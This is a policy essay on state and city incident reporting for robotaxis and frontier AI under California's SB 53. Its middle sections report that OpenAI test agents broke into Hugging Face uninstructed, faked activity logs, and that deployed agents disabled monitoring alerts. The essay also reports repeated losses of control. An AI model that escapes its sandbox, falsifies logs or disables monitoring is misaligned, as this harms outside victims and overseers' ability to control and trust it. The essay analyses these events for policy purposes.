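But the DMV was the first to take the cars off the road, suspending Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash. By then NHTSA had only opened a preliminary evaluation, the first step toward a possible recall. The evaluation covered four incidents, including two that Cruise had not reported and that had appeared only on social media. Between the crash and the suspension, Cruise's driverless cars kept carrying passengers in San Francisco with the same software.

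The DMV used its permit power to suspend Cruise, so the suspension supports state reports only indirectly. The DMV needed the facts before it could act, and it had to get them by asking for a video whose contents Cruise had not described. If the state had required a prompt and complete report, the suspension might have come a week or more earlier.

The federal recall required Cruise to fix its software before its driverless cars returned to the road in any state. California's suspension applied only within California, and Cruise had chosen on its own to stop operating in Phoenix and Austin.

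Having several recipients did not make Cruise more candid either. The DMV and the utilities commission heard much the same account as NHTSA, which left out that the car had moved again. The city's officials learned more because the video played without interruption and someone from the fire department asked whether the car had moved again. But the city had no power to suspend Cruise's operations, and the government of the place where harm occurs usually lacks that authority.

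California's new crash rule would not have helped much in the Cruise case, because it gives the DMV a copy of the federal report, and Cruise's first two federal reports left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. The DMV's new powers to demand footage and punish misleading submissions are more useful. California previously required collision reports only from test vehicles. In 2024 the Legislature considered a bill to extend the requirement to deployed vehicles. The bill did not become law, but the DMV's 2026 rules do the same.

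Sending incident reports to a state doesn't guarantee that the public will see them. MuckRock's *Cruise incident (Department of Motor Vehicles)* shows that when someone requested the DMV's file on the Cruise crash, the department withheld it under an exemption for licensing investigations.

### Objections to state reports

Opponents of separate state reports can also cite the Cruise case. In one day, the company briefed five sets of officials, with mostly different staff in each meeting. Only one employee joined all four video calls, and some of those who spoke to officials did not know about the dragging. One careful account to one agency might have been more accurate, but Cruise twice failed to give NHTSA such an account in writing.

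A stronger objection is that reporting forms differ between states. A company with the same software in Los Angeles, Houston and Miami answers to three quite different systems, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants Congress to clarify which level of government is responsible for what. California avoids the problem for crashes by using the federal definitions, deadlines and data fields. Its other reports add work, but a fleet already logs mileage and braking, so most of that work should be in setting up the files. California also trimmed its demands when the industry objected. It dropped disengagement reports and a plan to make truck companies submit every route they intended to use.

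Many states also lack engineers who could interpret the data. Sensor readings and braking commands are of no use to an office where nobody can read them, and even California reserves the right to consult outside experts on safety cases. This shortage should affect what a state collects more than whether it collects reports at all. A clerk with a spreadsheet can see that one company's vehicles crash six times as often per mile as another's, and can ask why. Most states will have to rely on NHTSA's engineers to diagnose the fault.

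More broadly, the states argue that they are responsible for the roads. In early 2026 the National Governors Association and seven other groups, including those of state legislatures, counties, mayors and motor vehicle administrators, issued a joint statement on possible federal legislation. They urged Congress to respect the role of state, territorial and local governments in ensuring "that proper safety measures are in place on roadways," the AASHTO Journal reported. In *SELF DRIVE Act*, a National Governors Association letter on an earlier bill of that name, governors and other state officials had already told Congress that policy on automated vehicles needs both a division of responsibilities and cooperation between federal and state governments.

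Congress is divided over separate state reports. The current SELF DRIVE Act would bar duplicate state and local crash reports but give those governments the right to read the federal repository, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*. Smart Cities Dive reports that a House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 on February 10, 2026, and that Representative Debbie Dingell, who had cosponsored it, withdrew her support and voted no.

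California would then probably lose its rule on crash reports, including the clause that requires companies to keep reporting if NHTSA rescinds its order. That clause would matter less, because NHTSA would find it harder to end a repository created by Congress than its own order. The state's reports on hard braking and system failures don't depend on a crash, so the bar may not apply to them. Without its own crash rule, though, the DMV would have to rely on what companies told the federal government, and Cruise gave the federal government a full account only in its third report.

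## The case for state reports from AI developers

If Congress ended separate crash reports to the states, NHTSA would still receive its own reports. But no general federal rule requires an AI developer to report that one of its models has done something dangerous. If the states don't require reports either, each company decides for itself what to disclose.

Supporters of state reporting argue that states can use their police power to fill this gap without waiting for Congress. State residents are also at risk, since a model that breaks into computer networks could reach a water utility in any state. Governments depend on AI developers for the facts even more than they depend on robotaxi companies, because a street crash leaves witnesses and a damaged car, while a developer may be the only one who knows that it lost control of a model during a test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting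 an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call this a major knowledge gap and note that companies might be reluctant to disclose serious events.

### How California's SB 53 works

California passed the first state law of this kind. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026.

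The reporting duty falls on frontier developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis of the bill, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers must report incidents regardless of their revenue, and those that take in more than $500 million a year have additional duties.

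Developers must report "critical safety incidents", and the law recognizes four kinds:

| Event | What else the law requires before the developer must report |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm from that risk |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
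| A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior | No harm, but the event must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

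These definitions leave out many events that a government might want to know about. If a thief copied a model's weights and sold them abroad, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until someone was hurt. An earlier version of the bill was broader. According to the committee's analysis, the limit to events that cause actual harm was one of the changes legislators made to answer opponents.

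A developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's response to disasters. According to the law's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, the reporting form must cover the incident's date, why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force with jurisdiction, within 24 hours. The developer may amend its report later but doesn't have to.

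Cal OES must review every report from a developer. Members of the public can also file reports through the same online portal. Cal OES or the attorney general may then pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary that combines the incidents and removes names. The reports themselves are exempt from California's public records law.

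Large developers also send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could alert the state to a danger before it causes an incident, but the law doesn't specify how companies must assess the risk.

The attorney general enforces the law, according to the bill's digest, posted by Sidley. The maximum penalty is $1 million, far below the limit under NHTSA's crash reporting order.

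### The federal alternative and the bar on local rules

SB 53 allows federal reporting to replace California's. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then counts as complying with the state's. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks California law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a developer that chose to follow it, at least until the developer withdrew its declaration.

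The federal standard does not have to require any report to California, so the state could stop receiving its own copies of incident reports. By contrast, California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires the same crash reports that NHTSA receives. Cal OES must cancel the federal standard's designation if the standard stops being equivalent.

Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies have begun adopting a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump laid out. The framework could qualify under SB 53 only if it included comparable standards for reporting incidents.

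SB 53 bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models, so San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, can't write its own reporting rule for the company. Cities also aren't on the list of governments to which Cal OES may send a report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena. New York's version, as Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators settled it when she signed the act in December 2025, has a different recipient and a much shorter deadline:

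| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC*, a June 2026 opinion column, that Illinois's main addition is a requirement for independent audits. The draft federal bill that would preempt state laws on AI development includes a similar requirement. The three state laws cap total penalties at between $1 million and $3 million.

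Identical definitions make compliance easier, but they also mean that an event outside California's definition is outside the other two, however short the deadline.

### Who learned of the Hugging Face break-in, and how

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, without being instructed to. About 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, and they gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

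| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
| The same week | OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities |
| August 3 | Fifteen states, led by Iowa, demanded information from OpenAI |
| August 10 | OpenAI answered questions at a California legislative hearing |
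| August 24 | Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena |
| September 30 | California's attorney general served a subpoena |
| November 16 | California's attorney general sued OpenAI |

The public learned of the break-in from its victim, Hugging Face, five days before OpenAI took responsibility. OpenAI has said it realized its agents were involved only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

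KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson mentioned the contact with authorities to Bloomberg, but it doesn't identify the authorities. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has said that his office was "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico story. So some officials may have heard early, but there is no sign that an AI reporting law required anyone to tell them. California does require disclosure of data breaches, but that duty falls on the company that was hacked.

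Other states had to ask OpenAI for information. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight and transparency". OpenAI promised the fifteen states a technical report, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena. Iowa and Alabama have no reporting law like SB 53, so their officials had to rely on general powers to protect consumers and personal data.

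OpenAI voluntarily published its own report on August 26 and gave investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, access to records. But the investigators could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. A government with a legal right to the facts would not have had to accept those terms.

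Other companies had the same problem. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the August 10 hearing that the company had searched 141,000 of its own test logs after the OpenAI incident and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations. Guru said Anthropic had notified those organizations and its partners and asked an outside group to review the cases. Meta disclosed similar incidents. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the incidents at either company.

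### Whether the break-in met California's definition

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later explained that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out three of the four kinds of incident. The fourth, deception that defeats a developer's controls or monitoring, is harder to rule out.

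The definition first requires that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, METR has since found that agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes this requirement easier to meet.

The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to bring out that behavior. Arnold and Llerena's reading of this condition is closer to the text than KQED's, which excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, and nothing suggests it meant to find out whether the agents would attack a real company.

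Finally, the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest requirement to meet, because the break-in did little financial harm and was far removed from anything that could kill dozens of people. Someone could reply that the event only has to show increased risk, and that hundreds of agents acting together outside human control do so. The law doesn't specify how to measure the increase. Cal OES probably has the stronger argument, but the question is close enough that a cautious developer might have filed a report anyway.

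A later disclosure fits the definition better. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because these agents were in use, the exception for tests seems less likely to apply. Whether their behavior met the requirement of increased catastrophic risk would still be in dispute. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 keeps the reports secret.

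Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that reviewed SB 53, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The first yearly summary should give the Legislature at least some idea of how many incidents Cal OES has reviewed. If there were none, legislators still wouldn't know whether companies had nothing to report or had read the definition of an incident narrowly.

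### Proposals to widen the definition

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or testing, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Under the proposal, developers would monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

That wording would cover Hugging Face, but probably not agents that switched off OpenAI's own monitoring, because no outside organization's data would be at risk. The proposal also addresses only part of the problem. SB 53 already applies to models in internal use, and the reporting form must record whether an incident involved one. The larger obstacle in July was that an incident had to involve death, injury or catastrophic risk.

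Arnold and Llerena would drop that requirement for the most serious events, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control. More generally, they want reporting to depend on whether an event would change what governments know about the risks. A model's unexpected ability to hack would qualify even if nobody had been hurt. Their test is vaguer than a count of deaths, so they would let an agency write detailed rules and revise them as some events become familiar.

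Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He has an interest in saying so, and no one can test the claim because the bill never took effect. But California could require a short report on every loss of control without reviving the audits and shutdown powers that made SB 1047 controversial.

### What California's lawsuit and Europe's inquiries reveal

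The strongest evidence for a broader reporting duty comes from the California Attorney General's suit against OpenAI. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. More than 50 were therefore unknown to the public, and the state learned the total only after it had opened an investigation.

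Individual reports under SB 53 would have contained little detail. The law's form requires less than OpenAI disclosed in its public announcement in July. The number of reports would have been more useful. An office that received 80 short notices would have known by the summer that the Hugging Face incident was part of a pattern, and could have asked why.

The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI thwarted the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about some of the incidents. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with the attorney general. The complaint gives one side's account, and no court has ruled on it. The figure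 of 80 is more reliable than the allegation of obstruction because it rests on what OpenAI told the state.

The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither requires a company to notify the state of an incident. The attorney general is asking for court orders to stop the practices, for restitution, for any profits from them, and for penalties of $2,500 per violation of the competition law. A win for the state may change how OpenAI tests its models, but other developers will have no new duty to report.

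European officials have also had to ask for information. Euronews reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, so it may not cover such tests. Europe would then have a gap similar to California's, even though the Commission can impose much larger fines.

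### Harm without a fixed place

A robotaxi crash happens in one place, usually within the state that licensed the car and the city that sends the ambulance. An incident involving an AI model may have no single location, because the developer may be in one state, the servers in another and the victims in several countries.

OpenAI's incidents crossed national borders. Besides the Hugging Face attack, the complaint lists attacks on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. Reuters tied the company's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. The five datasets on Hugging Face could have belonged to customers anywhere.

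Misuse by people can be just as scattered. Guru described a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's model for an espionage campaign against 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic voluntarily shut the campaign down, notified the victims and worked with authorities. The case predates SB 53, but a similar campaign today would probably still not be reportable unless someone was hurt or the damage was enormous.

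SB 53 ties the reporting duty to the developer and its model, wherever the harm occurs. This makes sense, because a developer can easily identify its own models but may not know where all the victims are. Under this rule, California would receive a report on an incident that harmed only Germans, but Germany would have no right to that report. Cal OES may send reports to the federal government, which could warn other places, but the law doesn't require either step.

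The 24-hour rule is better suited to scattered harm. It directs the developer to an authority appropriate to the incident, so if a model were threatening patients in an Ohio hospital, the developer might have to call police in Ohio. But the rule applies only when death or serious injury is imminent, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

A place harmed by AI may not realize that AI was involved. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan mentioned a California city that a cyberattack had just forced to shut down its technology, including its 911 system. No one at that point in the hearing blamed an AI model. If one had been responsible, the city would have known about the outage within minutes, but the developer might have held the only evidence of the cause.

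Even if every state adopted SB 53's definition, it would still leave out foreign victims, and states would struggle to enforce a reporting duty against a developer abroad with no business in the United States. Arnold and Llerena suggest agreements between governments instead. The EU's AI Act already allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries that sign confidentiality agreements with them.

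### Whether a state emergency office can judge these events

Critics can fairly ask what Cal OES, best known for its work on wildfires, floods and earthquakes, would do with a report. Deciding whether a model deceived its developer takes people who understand how companies train and test models, and they are scarce in state government. Arnold and Llerena, who want more reporting, accept that states will often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle questions of national security. They warn that if reports stay in a state agency with limited authority, society will bear the burden of reporting and get little of the benefit. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also thinks the federal government should regulate these risks.

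Cal OES has more relevant experience than its name suggests. According to the California Legislature's *AB 979* (2025), it leads the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the hub of the state government's cybersecurity work, which shares information with local, state and federal agencies. The portal for AI incident reports is on the center's web page (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). In August the California Governor's Office (2026) announced a program that uses AI to help state agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure defend their networks. Guru told legislators that the state's security team had already found 40 vulnerabilities with Anthropic's publicly available models.

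That experience would help with an event like the Hugging Face break-in, where the state might need to warn other possible targets. It would be much less useful for judging whether a model had given someone real help with a biological weapon. Cal OES would need to pass that kind of report to federal scientists, which SB 53 allows.

The events of 2026 suggest that California's reporting system lacked investigative power more than expertise. Cal OES applied a narrow definition and reasonably concluded that OpenAI owed it no report. The attorney general's office, which also has no special knowledge of AI models, obtained the figure of 80 incidents because it could open an investigation and issue subpoenas. SB 53's reporting section gives Cal OES no comparable power to ask follow-up questions. The Department of Motor Vehicles, by contrast, can demand sensor data about a collision and ask a company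 about every similar incident.

Arnold and Llerena would give the agencies that receive AI reports the power to investigate and to specify what a report must contain. Because these powers could burden a company that is still trying to contain an incident, they would let a developer send a brief notice first and a full account once the incident is over. Cal OES could then hire outside engineers to read the full account, much as the Department of Motor Vehicles may consult experts on a robotaxi company's safety case.

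## The case for direct access by cities

Robotaxi companies log where, how often and for how long their cars stall, and in California they report many of those stops to the state. Supporters of direct access argue that a city should be able to read those reports itself, because it runs the fire engines, buses and streets that a stalled car blocks. A fire captain can see that a robotaxi is blocking an engine without the specialist knowledge needed to judge whether an AI model deceived its developer.

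San Francisco has argued for direct access in filings with the California Public Utilities Commission since January 2023. The city doesn't issue robotaxi permits, and the companies don't send it their incident reports. The city agencies that have complained most are the fire department and the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which manages the streets and runs Muni buses and trains.

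### What crash reports leave out

When a robotaxi blocks the doors of a fire station, an engine has to come from a station farther away. The federal order leaves out such events because the robotaxi hits nothing. The harm comes from the delay, and the person harmed may be half a mile from the robotaxi.

State rules did not cover these events either until 2025. Cruise and Waymo had been running driverless cars in San Francisco since 2022, but in June 2023 no California regulator required companies to report unplanned stops on the road, according to *Joint Post Workshop Comments* (2023) by the SFMTA and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. The city therefore built its own count from complaints by residents, transit operators and firefighters.

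San Francisco (2023) told the commission, in its request for a rehearing on Waymo's permit, that it had logged almost 600 incidents between June 2022 and June 2023 in which driverless cars interfered with other users of the street. On August 7, 2023, Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson testified that fire department staff had written 55 reports of interference with emergency response. Cars had blocked station doors, driven unpredictably into active scenes, and hit or nearly hit crews and equipment. The city had cited 18 such reports in its comments on the draft permit at the end of May. The number had tripled in about ten weeks, although crews may also have become more diligent about reporting.

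The companies also gave figures at the same hearing. Waymo said its staff had gone out to retrieve a car 58 times, with an average response time of 10 minutes. The city had repeatedly asked for such data and was hearing it for the first time. It objected that the companies had defined a retrieval themselves and that Waymo hadn't explained when it started timing a response. The count also left out cars that Waymo eventually moved by remote instruction, which might have blocked a fire engine in the meantime. Nicholson told the commission that a fire can double in size in one minute and that some cars had stayed in the way for 30 minutes.

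Three days later, the commission let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, at all hours and with no limit on fleet size. It didn't require the company to report interference with emergency crews.

### How stoppages became reportable

The California Public Utilities Commission changed its position in November 2024. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a stoppage event as one in which a car operating under a commission permit stops, can't proceed without outside help, and stays stopped for a specified time. Advice from a remote employee counts as outside help. Waiting at a red light or dropping off a passenger doesn't count as a stop.

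The commission's staff had first proposed that companies report every occasion on which a car put itself into a minimal risk condition, or safe stop. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wanted to report only stops that ended with an employee retrieving the car. San Francisco wanted every unplanned stop of at least 30 seconds that needed human help. The commission split the difference by setting two thresholds:

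| Length of the stop | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds or more | Monthly totals and averages for the whole fleet, such as the median time to get a car moving |
| Two minutes or more | A separate record of each event, with its start and end times, its coordinates, what the car was blocking and how the stop ended |

The records of stops that pass the two-minute threshold contain much of what a fire department would want. For each one, the company must state whether the car blocked a fire station, a transit lane or the path of an emergency vehicle with its lights and sirens on. But a car that blocks an ambulance for 90 seconds appears only in a monthly average. The commission regulates passenger service, and two minutes is a reasonable threshold for finding stranded riders, but a fire chief would probably have chosen a shorter one.

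Delay also limits the reports' use. Companies file quarterly, a month after the quarter ends, so a report of a stall on January 1 may not reach the commission until May 1. The decision left open which parts of the reports the public, including the city, may see. San Francisco had asked for a chart specifying in advance which fields would be public, but the commission preferred to wait until companies had made complete confidentiality claims for the new data.

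### The blackout of December 20, 2025

A year later, a blackout tested the arrangement. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on December 20, 2025, cut electricity to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many Waymo cars stopped at or inside intersections. Waymo suspended service that evening.

The commission asked how the stalled cars had affected emergency crews. The city's answer, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), shows how much a city can reconstruct without the companies' data. Its dispatch records tie Waymo cars to three fire department calls:

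- Firefighters sent to the burning substation had to move a Waymo car so that more engines could get in.
- A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call near Seventh and Natoma Streets, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A car blocked Grant Avenue as a second unit was heading to a working fire. Twenty-one minutes after the city first told the companies to avoid the area, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

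Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly, as he had done during an emergency in June 2025.

For the city as a whole, the records are much thinner. Waymo voluntarily gave the commission three figures, which fill some of the gaps:

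| | City records | Waymo's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in the outage area | None | 829 between noon and 11 p.m. |
| Stops | 42 reported incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, against six the Saturday before | 1,593 stops of more than two minutes |
| How the stops ended | First responders moved cars in at least four incidents | In 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on without manual retrieval |
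| Where the stops were and how long they lasted | Known only for some of the reported incidents | Not disclosed to the city |

The city received about one report for every 38 stops that Waymo counted. The ratio is rough because the two counts cover slightly different hours and a quarter of the reports mention more than one car. Most of the stops may have lasted three minutes on quiet streets and bothered nobody, or many may have blocked buses and fire engines whose crews were too busy to report them. SFMTA believes its own records greatly undercount the delays to transit, because its controllers heard of more cases than they logged. The start times and coordinates of the stops would help a lot to settle the question. Waymo gave the commission detailed reports on its stoppages, but the city can't read them because Waymo claimed confidentiality.

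Most of that day's 911 calls had nothing to do with robotaxis, and San Francisco acknowledged that it's hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout. The city asked for the data so it could prepare for worse emergencies, such as an earthquake, when there may be many more driverless cars on the road. If the stops had clustered near a fire station or a Waymo depot, for example, planners would want to know before the next blackout.

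Access to the state's reports wouldn't have helped the dispatchers that evening, because reports for the last quarter of 2025 weren't due until February 1, 43 days after the blackout. The dispatchers needed someone to answer the phone and move the cars. A right to read past reports would help a city with planning, but the city also needs companies to have a separate duty to respond to emergencies as they happen.

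### The traffic jams of July 4, 2026

Robotaxis caused trouble again on July 4, when dozens stalled in gridlock after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge and several ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). The police confirmed only that at least one automated vehicle was blocking traffic (KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4*).

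Accounts of the cause differ too. According to KALW's *New federal bill would create safety regulations for driverless cars* (2026), dozens of Waymo cars created an hours-long jam in the Presidio, a large park near the bridge. In KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026), the company says the batteries died while the cars were stuck in heavy traffic. If so, the traffic stalled some of the cars, which then made the traffic worse.

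Under the state's definition, a robotaxi waiting for the car in front to move doesn't count as a stoppage event, because it can proceed without help, but it does count once its battery dies. The time and place of each dead battery would show whether the robotaxis had started the jam or were already stuck in it. Companies' reports for July through September were due at the commission on November 1.

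### The Austin school buses

Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, gave a local government better evidence than San Francisco had. The Austin Independent School District put them on all its buses in 2016 to catch drivers who pass while children are getting on or off (NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*). Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus with its red lights flashing.

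On October 17, 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo after media reports that one of its cars had passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened. The news prompted the Austin school district to review its own video. Its bus drivers hadn't reported anything, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the video showed Waymo cars passing buses as far back as the first week of classes in August.

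Waymo wrote to Austin ISD on November 5 that software updates had dealt with the problem. On November 20 the district's lawyers replied that they had counted 19 violations, five of them after that letter. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) demanded that Waymo stop operating for about four hours each morning and four each afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

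The letter reached NHTSA within four days. On November 24 the head of its defects office, Tanya Topka, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating during those hours and whether it planned to file a recall for the fix (Topka 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On December 5 Waymo announced a recall but said it wouldn't suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Five days later it filed the recall papers for 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that cars stopping for a bus would sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm.

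The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Education Week (2026) put the number at 23 when it reported that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had opened its own investigation on January 23. The board investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't order them.

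In one of the January cases, a remote employee more than a thousand miles away made the mistake that led to the violation. On the morning of January 12, a Waymo car with nobody inside correctly stopped for a bus on East Oltorf Street, then asked an employee in Novi, Michigan, whether it was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms (NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026)).

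On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. News reports still cite 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but all 19 in Austin happened before November 20, 2025, so NHTSA must know of many later ones. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*), but a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited.

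None of the cases the district documented involved a collision, so the federal order didn't require Waymo to report them. The district had the evidence only because it had bought cameras nine years earlier to catch human drivers. Few local agencies record driverless cars' mistakes so systematically. San Francisco's fire department, for example, had to rely on written reports from its crews.

The district managed without access to company reports, so the case doesn't prove that a city needs it. The district could mail Waymo tickets, but it lacked the authority to keep the cars away from its buses for a few hours a day. NHTSA could have a defect corrected in every city at once, and it acted sooner because a local government had counted the incidents.

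### How states limit city authority

A 2017 Texas law, S.B. 2205, bars cities and other political subdivisions from regulating the operation of automated vehicles. Local police and school districts can still enforce ordinary traffic law against the companies, which is why the Austin school district could send tickets. But Austin can't ban driverless cars from certain streets during school hours, because that would regulate their operation.

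California's two state permits have a similar effect, because the agencies that issue them don't need a city's consent. San Francisco can only file comments and protests, as it did against Waymo's permit. In 2023 it also complained that it lacked the tools to enforce traffic law against driverless cars.

A city may have little power even where the state hasn't acted. Virginia has no law on automated vehicles, but under the Dillon Rule its local governments have only the powers the state grants them. State lawmakers set up an eight-member group to recommend rules, and Arlington County, just outside Washington, had no seat on it. All Virginia News' *Arlington wants a say as Virginia lawmakers weigh rules for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that in August the group recommended a pilot program under the state motor vehicle department. Waymo has already sent cars with human drivers to map Arlington's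 streets.

A state can let a city read reports about incidents on its own streets without letting it write its own vehicle rules. States have a good reason to keep control of the rules, because one robotaxi trip can cross three or four city limits and a company can't redesign its service at each one, but that reason doesn't apply to sharing reports.

### What cities have tried instead

Boston has used its leverage over self-driving companies that want to operate there. In January 2017, the start-up nuTonomy began tests in a waterfront industrial district under an agreement with the city and the state. It could expand to other neighborhoods only in stages, and it sent the city regular progress reports. In 2025, after Waymo had mapped Boston's streets, city council members proposed an ordinance requiring a human safety operator in every commercial automated vehicle.

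Bargaining of this kind works best before a company has permission to operate. SFMTA has noticed that companies in California cooperate most with local agencies while a permit decision is pending. After that, a city has little to offer in return for information.

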